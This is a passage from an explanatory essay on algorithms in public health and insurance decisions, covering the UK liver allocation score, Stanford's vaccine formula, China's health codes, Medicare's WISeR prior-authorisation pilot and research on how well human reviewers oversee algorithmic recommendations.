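The UK's Transplant Benefit Score also estimates risk from past records, but uses it to choose between patients who all need the same organ. Livers used to go to transplant centres by region, and doctors there ranked their own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages donated organs, has offered most livers from donors who die while on life support, after their brain has stopped working, to a named patient anywhere in the country.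 For each liver and each compatible adult with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, its computer works out:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the transplant team turns it down, the liver goes to the next patient. The team normally can't give the liver to a different patient whom it considers more deserving, although centres could do so for a few months early in the pandemic.

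The most contentious value judgement is probably the five-year limit. Consider two invented patients:

| | Aged 60 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, with the liver | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Years lived in the next five, without it | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Score** | **3.0** | **2.0** |
| Total years gained over a lifetime | 11 | 32 |

The older patient gets the liver because the score ignores survival after the fifth year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states two aims, more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. In this example, the score serves the second aim better than the first. Counting whole lifetimes would put the younger patient first, but it would require predicting survival decades ahead and would give older patients much less chance of a transplant.

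Younger patients have complained that the scheme works against them. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that they were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some young patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they become. The public body told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the scheme saves lives.

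If older patients are more likely to die soon without a transplant, a system designed to prevent deaths will make younger ones wait longer, and many people would think that fair. A difference in waiting times therefore doesn't by itself show that the system is unfair. The same reasoning doesn't so easily answer the argument that some young patients can't get a liver at all, because those patients are already very ill.

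Some also doubt whether the score measures benefit correctly. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) raised concerns about transparency and bias. NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the statistical estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in its committees, it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital, although this was a significant predictor in the statistical analysis. Experts thus overruled the model by changing the formula for all patients.

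NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that a September 2019 update for kidney and pancreas transplants unintentionally changed which liver patients appeared on the list for offers. The change took eight days to remove. The scheme was still running when the review appeared in October 2025.

### A faulty formula and a misused code

Stanford Medicine's vaccine algorithm of December 2020 ranked thousands of hospital workers without machine learning. STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) describes a rules-based formula that used their age, their job and public health guidance. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that only seven of the first 5,000 doses went to residents, the qualified doctors still in training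 who were treating COVID-19 patients. The hospital had about 1,300 residents and fellows.

An invented formula shows how this can happen. Suppose staff get half a point for each year of age and 10 points for seeing patients every day. A 68-year-old manager who works from home scores 34, and a 29-year-old doctor in the emergency department scores 24.5. The doctor would go first only if seeing patients were worth more than 19.5 points. Whoever sets the points for seeing patients decides how to weigh the risk of catching and spreading an infection against the risk of dying from it, which rises with age.

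Managers could have overridden the result. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), residents wrote that, as they understood it, somebody had identified the error on Tuesday and the leadership had decided not to revise the plan before releasing it on Friday. If they were right, the leadership was partly at fault as well as the algorithm. About 100 residents protested that Friday, and a manager told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). The hospital's leaders apologised, dropped the formula and gave more doses to front-line residents. One resident told The Stanford Daily that residents, programme directors and heads of department had taken no part in the original decision (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*).

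During the pandemic, Chinese cities controlled people's movements with a coloured code on their phones, and people misused their power to override the system. A green code let its holder travel and enter buildings, while a red one marked the holder as a health risk and restricted their movement. Fournier-Tombs includes Chinese contact-tracing apps in her account of AI in public health, and says their data could include people's movements and credit card history. The codes enforced zero COVID, a policy of restricting many healthy people's movement if necessary to stop a few infected people.

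In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that some of them had green codes that turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. According to Patricia Thornton, 1,317 depositors, including some from distant provinces, reported suspicious changes to their codes.

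An official investigation found that two officials had decided to give the Henan bank depositors red codes, according to Sixth Tone. They had ordered three others to do it, including an employee of the city's data bureau. No model had judged the depositors to be infectious. The authorities sacked at least one of the five and disciplined the others. Three weeks later, more depositors reported red codes, and many said theirs turned green as soon as they called a city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). China stopped requiring the codes in most public places in December 2022, when it abandoned zero COVID.

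Being able to correct codes by hand is useful when the data are wrong. But in Zhengzhou, the phones at the station enforced false codes as automatically as true ones, so a few officials could detain more than a thousand people without sending police to stop each of them.

### Where the systems fall on the scale

The table places the six on the five-step scale, which runs from describing to acting.

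| System | Technology | Step | What people could still change | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's vaccine formula | Points formula | Recommends | Managers could revise the list before releasing it | Dropped in December 2020 |
| QCovid | Statistical model | Sets a default | Doctors could add or remove patients | List closed in June 2022 |
| UK liver score | Statistical model | Sets a default | Transplant teams can decline an offer | In use in October 2025 |
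| Eva | Machine learning | Acts on tests; recommends on countries | Officials set test budgets and decided the grey list | Stopped in autumn 2020 |
| SAHELI | Machine learning | Acts | Health workers decide what to say on a call | Research project ended in summer 2025 |
| China's health codes | Personal data, rules and manual changes | Acts | Officials could change a person's colour | Mostly abandoned in December 2022 |

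Some failures are obvious without a comparison group. Stanford's formula clearly went wrong when it allotted residents only seven of 5,000 doses, and the red codes in Henan were clearly wrong too. But showing that a system helped requires knowing what would have happened without it. Among the designers of these six systems, only SAHELI's randomly assigned people to find this out.

Before 2018, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a liver transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the new scheme, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The score may explain the better years, but other things also changed. For example, the proportion of livers that surgeons retrieved from donors whose hearts had stopped varied between 26% and 55%. The score doesn't allocate these livers, and more of them would reduce deaths on the list however it ranked patients. The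 pandemic also disrupted the waiting list and the operations. No group of patients stayed under the old rules through the same years, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

Comparing the death rates of people on the QCovid list and people not on it would be misleading. The model selected those most likely to die, so they could have had a higher death rate even if the list saved many of them. A fairer test would compare people just above the risk threshold with people just below it. Someone with a risk of 0.51% is almost the same as someone with a risk of 0.49%, but only the first would have received a letter. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that doctors could see which patients had narrowly missed the threshold and may have added some of them. They would also need a great many people close to the threshold, because at a risk of 0.5% only about one person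 in 200 would be expected to die.

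## What happens when public insurers use AI to decide who gets care?

A public insurer often has to judge whether a particular patient needs the treatment a doctor has recommended. Oregon will have to base refusals on this judgement from 2027, when it can no longer rely on a treatment's place on a list. Software already helps make these judgements elsewhere. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities, has been testing AI-assisted reviews in six states since January 2026. The private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to traditional Medicare, and many state Medicaid programmes also automate parts of the work. Most of them say they let software approve requests but require a person to make any denial.

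### How prior authorisation works

Prior authorisation is the approval that a doctor must get from a payer before giving a treatment, or before the payer will cover it. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) sets out the process and the points where automation enters. (MACPAC, the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, advises Congress.)

1. A doctor's office sends the payer a request with the patient's records. AI can fill in the form or draft the supporting letter. In one case study, this cut the drafting time from between one and two hours to 10 minutes.
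2. The payer sorts the request. Software can turn a fax into searchable text and send a drug request to a pharmacist.
3. The payer compares the records with its criteria for medical necessity. Usually a rules-based algorithm does this with if-then statements, such as allowing a scan if the patient has a certain diagnosis. More advanced AI can also extract information from clinical notes.
4. The payer approves the request, asks for more documents, approves less than the doctor wanted or denies it. Some systems approve requests that no person has looked at, and pass the others to a clinician.
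5. The patient or doctor can appeal against a denial. AI can find documents for the appeal or summarise the reviewers' notes.

At the fourth step, the same system can occupy two points on the scale from describing to acting. It acts when it approves a scan by itself, but only recommends when it sends a request to a clinician with a suggested answer. Vendors have reported that automatic approval takes a median of 29 seconds in some cases.

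### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) describes a six-year programme starting on 1 January 2026. The programme began with 13 services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections into the spine and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. It excludes emergencies, services covered only for hospital inpatients, and treatments where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk.

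A private technology company reviews the requests in each state. If it approves one, the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims will generally pay, and if it doesn't, the contractor will deny the claim. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. This account comes from a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The ruling is reproduced from the Senate record by congress.wiki (2026).

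CMS requires licensed clinicians to make every recommendation not to pay, and a spokesman told KFF Health News that a "qualified human clinician" would review each request before any denial. But these clinicians review requests on behalf of the companies, and GAO concluded in May 2026 that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it.

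CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. Mondaq puts the maximum share at 20%, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at 25%. A company earns nothing from a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. A low score for speed and accuracy also reduces its pay, but by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records.

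Suppose two companies each review 1,000 requests for a procedure costing 5,000 dollars and keep 20% of the savings, which is 1,000 dollars for each denial that stands. The first denies 100 requests and loses no appeals. The second denies 300, loses 20 appeals and takes a 10% cut for low quality:

First company: 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 dollars  
Second company: (300 − 20) × 1,000 × 0.9 = 252,000 dollars

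The second company earns two and a half times as much if few patients appeal, even if most of its extra denials were wrong. CMS could still demand changes or withhold payment. A company's income rises with the value of the care it refuses, although a CMS spokesman said that the companies' pay can't be "tied to denial rates". CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy site that opposes the pilot. Medicare's regional contractors don't have this incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

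### Why CMS wanted it

CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*, which invited companies to apply, cites an estimate that a quarter of American health spending is wasteful. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by doing more procedures, and an audit after payment has to recover money already spent. Checking before treatment can also spare a patient a useless operation. CMS estimated that Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion in 2022 on low-value care among the services it chose, according to Generations' *New CMS WISeR Model Revives Concerns of Prior Authorization and Artificial Intelligence*.

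The case is strongest for skin substitutes. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on them had risen by nearly 700% in two years and raised "major concerns about fraud, waste, and abuse", according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* analyses spending on the chosen services. Financial Express reports that KFF found these services cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes. The other services together therefore cost about $2 billion.

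KFF also found that average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Prior authorisation can stop a doctor from using a product unnecessarily, but it doesn't lower the price when the use is justified. The spending figures are a much weaker justification for reviewing spinal injections, which account for many of the complaints from patients.

### Delays and denials in the first months

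CMS expects the companies to answer within 72 hours. EFF's lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026, including a report of one request that had waited 83 days. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what CMS told them:

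| State | Company | Problem in CMS's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working a month after its planned opening |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter in the release |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter in the release |
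| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of denial |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start, and said they hadn't affected its clinical reviews. These explanations are plausible, since the programme began about six months after it was announced. The letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But whatever caused the delays, they affected patients. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he spent 10 hours on the road for one spinal injection because he learned of the new requirement only when he arrived.

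Critics often quote an approval rate of 47%. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, this is the share of requests that Virtix, a Washington contractor, had approved by 30 March 2026. The figure appears to come from a status report of that date on two companies, which is among EFF's records. EFF says the report shows that Virtix denied more requests than it approved, which is consistent with 47%. The number of denials is less certain. EFF's post gives more than 20,000 for the two companies over three months, but Financial Express attributes the number 5,944 to EFF.

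Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. EFF's complaint contrasts the Texas rate with about 92% in Medicare Advantage, according to Mondaq. The comparison is unfair because CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing, while Medicare Advantage insurers review a much wider range. A low approval rate could mean that reviewers are too strict or that many requests are unjustified. Independent clinicians could check by reviewing a random sample of the denials. CMS audits the companies, and in June members of Congress asked when it would release the results, according to Healthcare Dive.

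Efforts in Congress to stop the pilot have failed so far. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress passed a temporary spending law without the ban. That law expires on 11 December 2026.

### Did AI reduce the care that people received?

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured how much treatment fell during the pilot, in a research letter published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in October 2026. They compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences:

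effect = (after − before in the six states) − (after − before elsewhere)

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 109.6 a month (15.0%) in each pilot state relative to the other states, and visits for the other chosen services fell by 56.3 (19.5%). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, so a general decline in the pilot states is an unlikely explanation.

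This is fairly good evidence that the programme reduced treatment. As Neprash said, it doesn't show whether patients lost useful care or avoided useless care. It also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the programme introduced AI and prior authorisation for most of these services on the same day. The same forms and waiting might have reduced treatment just as much if the reviewers had not used AI. To measure the difference, CMS would have to assign some requests at random to reviewers who don't see the software's output.

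The evidence from Medicare Advantage is weaker because it has no comparison group. In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee reported on how three large insurers handled post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. CEPR notes that UnitedHealthcare praised its "Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization" in internal documents.

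UnitedHealthcare's denials rose from 109 to 227 per 1,000 requests in two years. Automation may have caused the rise, but other things may have changed too. The first figure comes from the first year of the pandemic, when insurers may have relaxed their checks to help hospitals free up beds. Doctors may also have requested care for different kinds of patients, or managers may have tightened the criteria that both people and software applied. The evidence that automation caused the rise would be much stronger if UnitedHealthcare had introduced the software in some regions before others and denials had risen first in those regions. MACPAC, which cites the figures, says only that the changes "coincided" and that no study has compared denial rates with and without automation.

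The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a model that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used in Medicare Advantage. It estimates how many days of post-acute care a patient will need by comparing the patient with similar past patients. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used the model to override doctors and cut off payment too early. UnitedHealth said the tool helped plan care and didn't make coverage decisions.

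In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead. The patients' plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends on whether they actually did. The ruling did not decide whether the model had caused wrongful denials.

Even if a model accurately predicts how long patients will need care, an insurer that uses its predictions as limits could stop paying too early. Suppose half of all patients like a particular woman leave a nursing home within 17 days. Seventeen days is then a sensible basis for planning her care. But if the insurer stops paying for every such patient on day 17, it stops too early for about half of them.

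### What MACPAC found in Medicaid

Automation in Medicaid is harder to track because no federal rule requires states to ask insurers how they use it. For its June 2026 chapter, MACPAC reviewed federal and state policies and published research. It also interviewed representatives of states, technology vendors, doctors, patients and managed care plans, the private insurers that states pay to cover many Medicaid patients. It focused on decisions about medical necessity and left out appeals and how payers set their criteria.

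Every state and plan in the interviews used some automation, most often rules-based algorithms. Some let their systems approve requests without human review. The states and plans consistently said that software never denied a request on medical grounds and that a clinician reviewed every such denial. One state let software reject requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information, but the doctor received an explanation and an invitation to submit a new request.

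Those accounts come from organisations describing their own practice, and none of the states interviewed had a routine way to check how its plans used automation. One patients' advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in a state's algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people. If reviewers were checking that state's denials, they missed the error.

MACPAC made four recommendations:

1. CMS should issue guidance that someone with suitable expertise must review and authorise every denial or reduction of care on medical grounds in managed care. Software alone couldn't make such decisions, and each would have to reflect the individual patient's needs.
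2. CMS should change its regulations to require the same where states pay doctors directly, because the present rules for managed care don't extend to those programmes.
3. CMS should explain how states can use their existing inspections and annual reports to oversee automation by insurers.
4. States should amend their contracts to make insurers disclose how they use automation, including how they test and supervise it.

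The first two recommendations would mostly turn what states and insurers say they already do into a clear requirement. The Congressional Budget Office expects neither to affect direct federal spending on Medicaid. The other two could matter more, because a state may currently notice a faulty system only when denials rise sharply. Disclosure would help more if insurers also had to report how many requests the software approved, how many it referred to a person and how many of those the person denied.

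### Machines may approve, only people may deny

The case for this rule is that a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, whereas a wrongful denial can leave a patient in pain or without rehabilitation. If wrongful denials are usually worse, it makes sense for clinicians to spend their time on possible denials and let software handle the easy approvals. The rule also means that a person can consider facts the criteria omit and explain a refusal to the patient. Cohere has said that its technology in Texas is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals".

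But software can affect who gets denied without issuing any denials. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 meet its criteria. The software approves those it is confident about and sends the rest to clinicians, who wrongly deny one in ten of the valid requests they see. The insurer can choose how confident the software must be:

| | Lower confidence required | Higher confidence required |
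|---|---|---|
| Valid requests approved at once | 790 | 500 |
| Invalid requests approved at once | 60 | 10 |
| Valid requests sent to a clinician | 10 | 300 |
| Valid requests wrongly denied | 1 | 30 |

Raising the confidence threshold prevents 50 unjustified approvals but causes 29 more wrongful denials and makes 290 more patients with valid requests wait. A person makes every denial in both columns, but whoever sets the threshold determines how many valid requests are at risk. Setting it is a value judgement, like setting the threshold for closing schools.

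Automated review may burden some patients more than others. A state official told MACPAC that Medicaid patients may have less of a "digital footprint", such as electronic health records, than other people. If software approves requests only when the records are complete, it will refer a larger share of these patients' requests to clinicians, even if their medical need is the same. Because such software issues no denials itself, an insurer that checked only its denials for bias would miss this disparity.

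The clinicians might also make more than one error in ten if they see which requests the software has flagged before they read the file. Experiments have tested how far reviewers follow such advice, but a reviewer with too little time can't do much better than the software anyway. According to KFF Health News, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request over two months. Cigna says that it used simple sorting software, not AI, and didn't use it for prior authorisation, but the case shows how little work a person may do to satisfy a requirement for human review.

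Delay can have the same effect as a denial. The rule about who may deny a request did not help patients in the 459 New Jersey cases that were waiting for a decision letter. Some people may stop seeking treatment and some doctors may stop offering it, so part of the fall that Neprash and Barnett measured could consist of requests that nobody made. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, told KFF Health News that long appeals favour insurers when a patient has only a few years to live, because the patient may die before the appeal ends. The danger would grow if CMS extended WISeR to cancer treatment or air ambulances, both of which are listed as possibilities in a planning document that EFF obtained.

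Automatic approval also has risks, because it removes the check that prior authorisation exists to provide. A dishonest supplier of skin substitutes could learn which answers get approved and give them every time, at taxpayers' expense. Patients can still face delays too. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS shortly before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its system was ready, but doctors there still complained in March of waiting weeks for answers.

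A deadline would address delay more directly than a reviewer does. A request could count as approved if nobody answered it within 72 hours, so the company would bear the consequences of its own backlog. Some unjustified care would get through, so CMS might want to exclude skin substitutes, where fraud is the main worry. CMS has instead chosen to exempt doctors with good records. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that the exemption starts in Washington in July 2026 and requires at least 10 requests and a 90% approval rate. It won't help many doctors where a company approves only about half of all requests, and it lets the company's own decisions determine who can avoid its reviews.

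Neither remedy changes what the companies earn from a denial. CMS could instead pay them for the cost of each review, as it pays its regional contractors, so that they earned the same whether they approved or denied a request. They would then have less reason to look hard for waste, and CMS would have to judge their work by checking samples of both approvals and denials.

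## Does human review keep the decision human?

Medicare's rule that a clinician must make every denial is a form of human review, in which a person has to check or approve an output before it takes effect. For review to help, the reviewer has to notice and correct wrong recommendations without introducing errors into the right ones. Someone must also be able to explain a denial to the patient with reasons specific to her case.

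The first two tasks can conflict. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

errors after review = wrong recommendations missed + right recommendations spoiled

Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers miss 40% of the wrong recommendations and wrongly overturn 2% of the right ones, 40 + 18 = 58 errors remain. If they miss the same share of mistakes but wrongly overturn 10% of the right recommendations, the total is 40 + 90 = 130, and the insurer would do better without them. The result also depends on how accurate the software is. If a newer version makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000, the reviewers who cut 100 errors to 58 would leave about 8 + 20 = 28, more than the software makes alone.

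The sum leaves out the third task, explaining refusals. Reviewers who approve all of the software's recommendations add no errors, but they can explain a refusal only by repeating the recommendation.

### What governments ask of reviewers

Governments rely heavily on human review to make algorithms acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Ten of the documents concern American risk tools that Green chose because they were controversial, so the counts don't show how common each approach is.

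Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can evade a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Some laws let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision, but that helps only those who know about the right and can wait. Officials already have discretion in most high-stakes settings, such as criminal courts, and often use it badly. None of the documents that call for "meaningful" review defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green considers these conditions either unhelpful or very hard to achieve.

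He adds that ineffective review can itself cause harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and shifting blame to junior staff. A nurse who signs a wrongful denial appears responsible for it, even though she did not choose the criteria or her workload.

Green says that "the vast majority" of research shows people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Much of the evidence he cites comes from courts, policing and experiments with members of the public. Nurses and doctors who review treatment requests may do better or worse.

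### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act wrongly or to fail to act when they should. A reviewer might refuse an operation on the software's advice, even though a scan in the file justifies the surgery. A district officer might ignore a rise in fever cases because no dengue alert has arrived.

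Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

But people don't always defer to machines. In one experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias. This suggests that participants didn't defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, but they may still have relied too much on both.

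A second experiment replicated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence.

*'Just like I thought'* found that Dutch police officers who tried a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. This gives some hope that experienced officials will catch strange outputs, but it also means that a fair system may not correct an official's prejudice, because the official will follow it only when it agrees with them.

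Selective adherence could be hard for an insurer to spot. Suppose a reviewer believes that people with back pain exaggerate. She catches 80% of wrongful recommendations to deny knee surgery but only 20% of those to deny spinal injections. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, she catches half of them overall, and the insurer wouldn't see the gap from her overall rate. It would have to compare her decisions across conditions and groups of patients.

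### Overriding good advice

People can also reject recommendations that are better than their own judgement, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override advice to release defendants before trial, according to studies that Green reviews. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score, so human discretion made racial disparities worse in those courts.

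The best case for human review comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software there estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and staff use the score when they decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes showed the wrong score, which let researchers examine how staff responded. Decisions moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the county introduced the tool, but staff overrode many of its errors, as Green acknowledges. They presumably knew things about the families that the score didn't reflect.

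The type of task and the level of automation may help explain why hotline staff did better than many judges. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that both help determine whether people follow a system too readily or too rarely. An agency can examine these two factors, but it still has to test its own reviewers.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores usually vary by about 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

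People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). On tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, which is what most reviewers do, the second comparison gave g = −0.27.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was equally accurate in each, and produced both patterns:

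| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review, for example, will struggle to tell when the AI has misjudged one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both rows.

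The results varied widely between experiments, so an average can't predict how one insurer's reviewers will perform. The comparison is also demanding, because an agency may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will be more accurate. Many of the experiments tested members of the public or students, although some tested doctors. All are at least three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

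That improvement probably makes the problem worse for reviewers. AI alone can now outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, according to BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). The article adds that such tests don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice. For example, a doctor may know from talking to a patient that the patient can't manage the treatment the AI recommends, and a written test case might leave that out.

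A public body also needs more from review than accuracy. The experiments had to use tasks with measurable performance, so they can't show whether a person improves a decision about how much extra travel patients should accept to keep a rural clinic open. Researchers have no correct answer to score that decision against.

### When a score changes what people care about

When a decision involves competing goals, a score may affect how officials weigh those goals as well as what they believe. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested this with 2,140 members of the American public. Half considered whether to hold defendants in jail before trial, and the other half considered whether the government should lend applicants money for home improvements. A loan officer, for example, wants to avoid defaults,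 but the programme exists to help people whom banks turn away.

Some participants saw a machine-learning estimate of each person's risk, but no recommendation. Others saw neither. Those who saw the estimate might reject more applicants either because they thought the applicants riskier or because they cared more about risk. To distinguish these reasons, Green and Chen asked a separate quarter of participants only to predict the risk, with or without the estimate. These predictions showed roughly how risky each person looked to the participants making decisions.

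Suppose people who saw the estimate and people who didn't both put an applicant's chance of default at 30%. If 40% of those who saw it reject her, compared with 30% of those who didn't, then seeing the estimate has made them more averse to the same risk.

In the loan cases, participants who saw the estimate became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial cases, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Green and Chen calculated both figures with simulations that compared this behaviour with what would have happened if the estimates had only improved people's predictions.

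The participants were not officials, and their decisions had no real consequences for defendants or loan applicants. Green and Chen point out that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as other people, but the size of the effect among officials is unknown. If it also occurs among people who review treatment requests, a figure such as "70% likely to be unnecessary" could lead them to give less weight to a patient's pain. The policy would then become stricter without anyone choosing to change it, even though a person still made every decision.

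### Six hundred cases a day

Even a reviewer with good judgement needs time to use it. Suppose an insurer's software produces 600 recommendations a day for three reviewers, each with six working hours:

3 reviewers × 6 hours × 60 minutes = 1,080 minutes  
1,080 ÷ 600 = 1.8 minutes a case

That may be enough for a routine scan. But if a careful reading takes 12 minutes, the three reviewers can read only 90 files a day, and the insurer would need 20 reviewers to read all 600. The three could instead glance at every case for 30 seconds and read 65 files in full each day, but someone would have to choose which 65. If the software selects the cases where its confidence is lowest, the reviewers will rarely open a file where its confidence is high but its answer is wrong. Choosing 15 of the 65 at random would give the insurer 300 independent checks over 20 working days.

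Doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Software called PXDX flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match a test or procedure that the company considered acceptable, and doctors signed off the denials in batches, according to former employees cited by Consumer Action (2023). ProPublica's investigation found that they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, which adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

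One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to a passage quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. Spending eight hours a day on them for 22 days would allow less than 11 seconds per claim. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

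Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Faster payment benefits patients whose codes match, but claims without matching codes could still be denied hastily.

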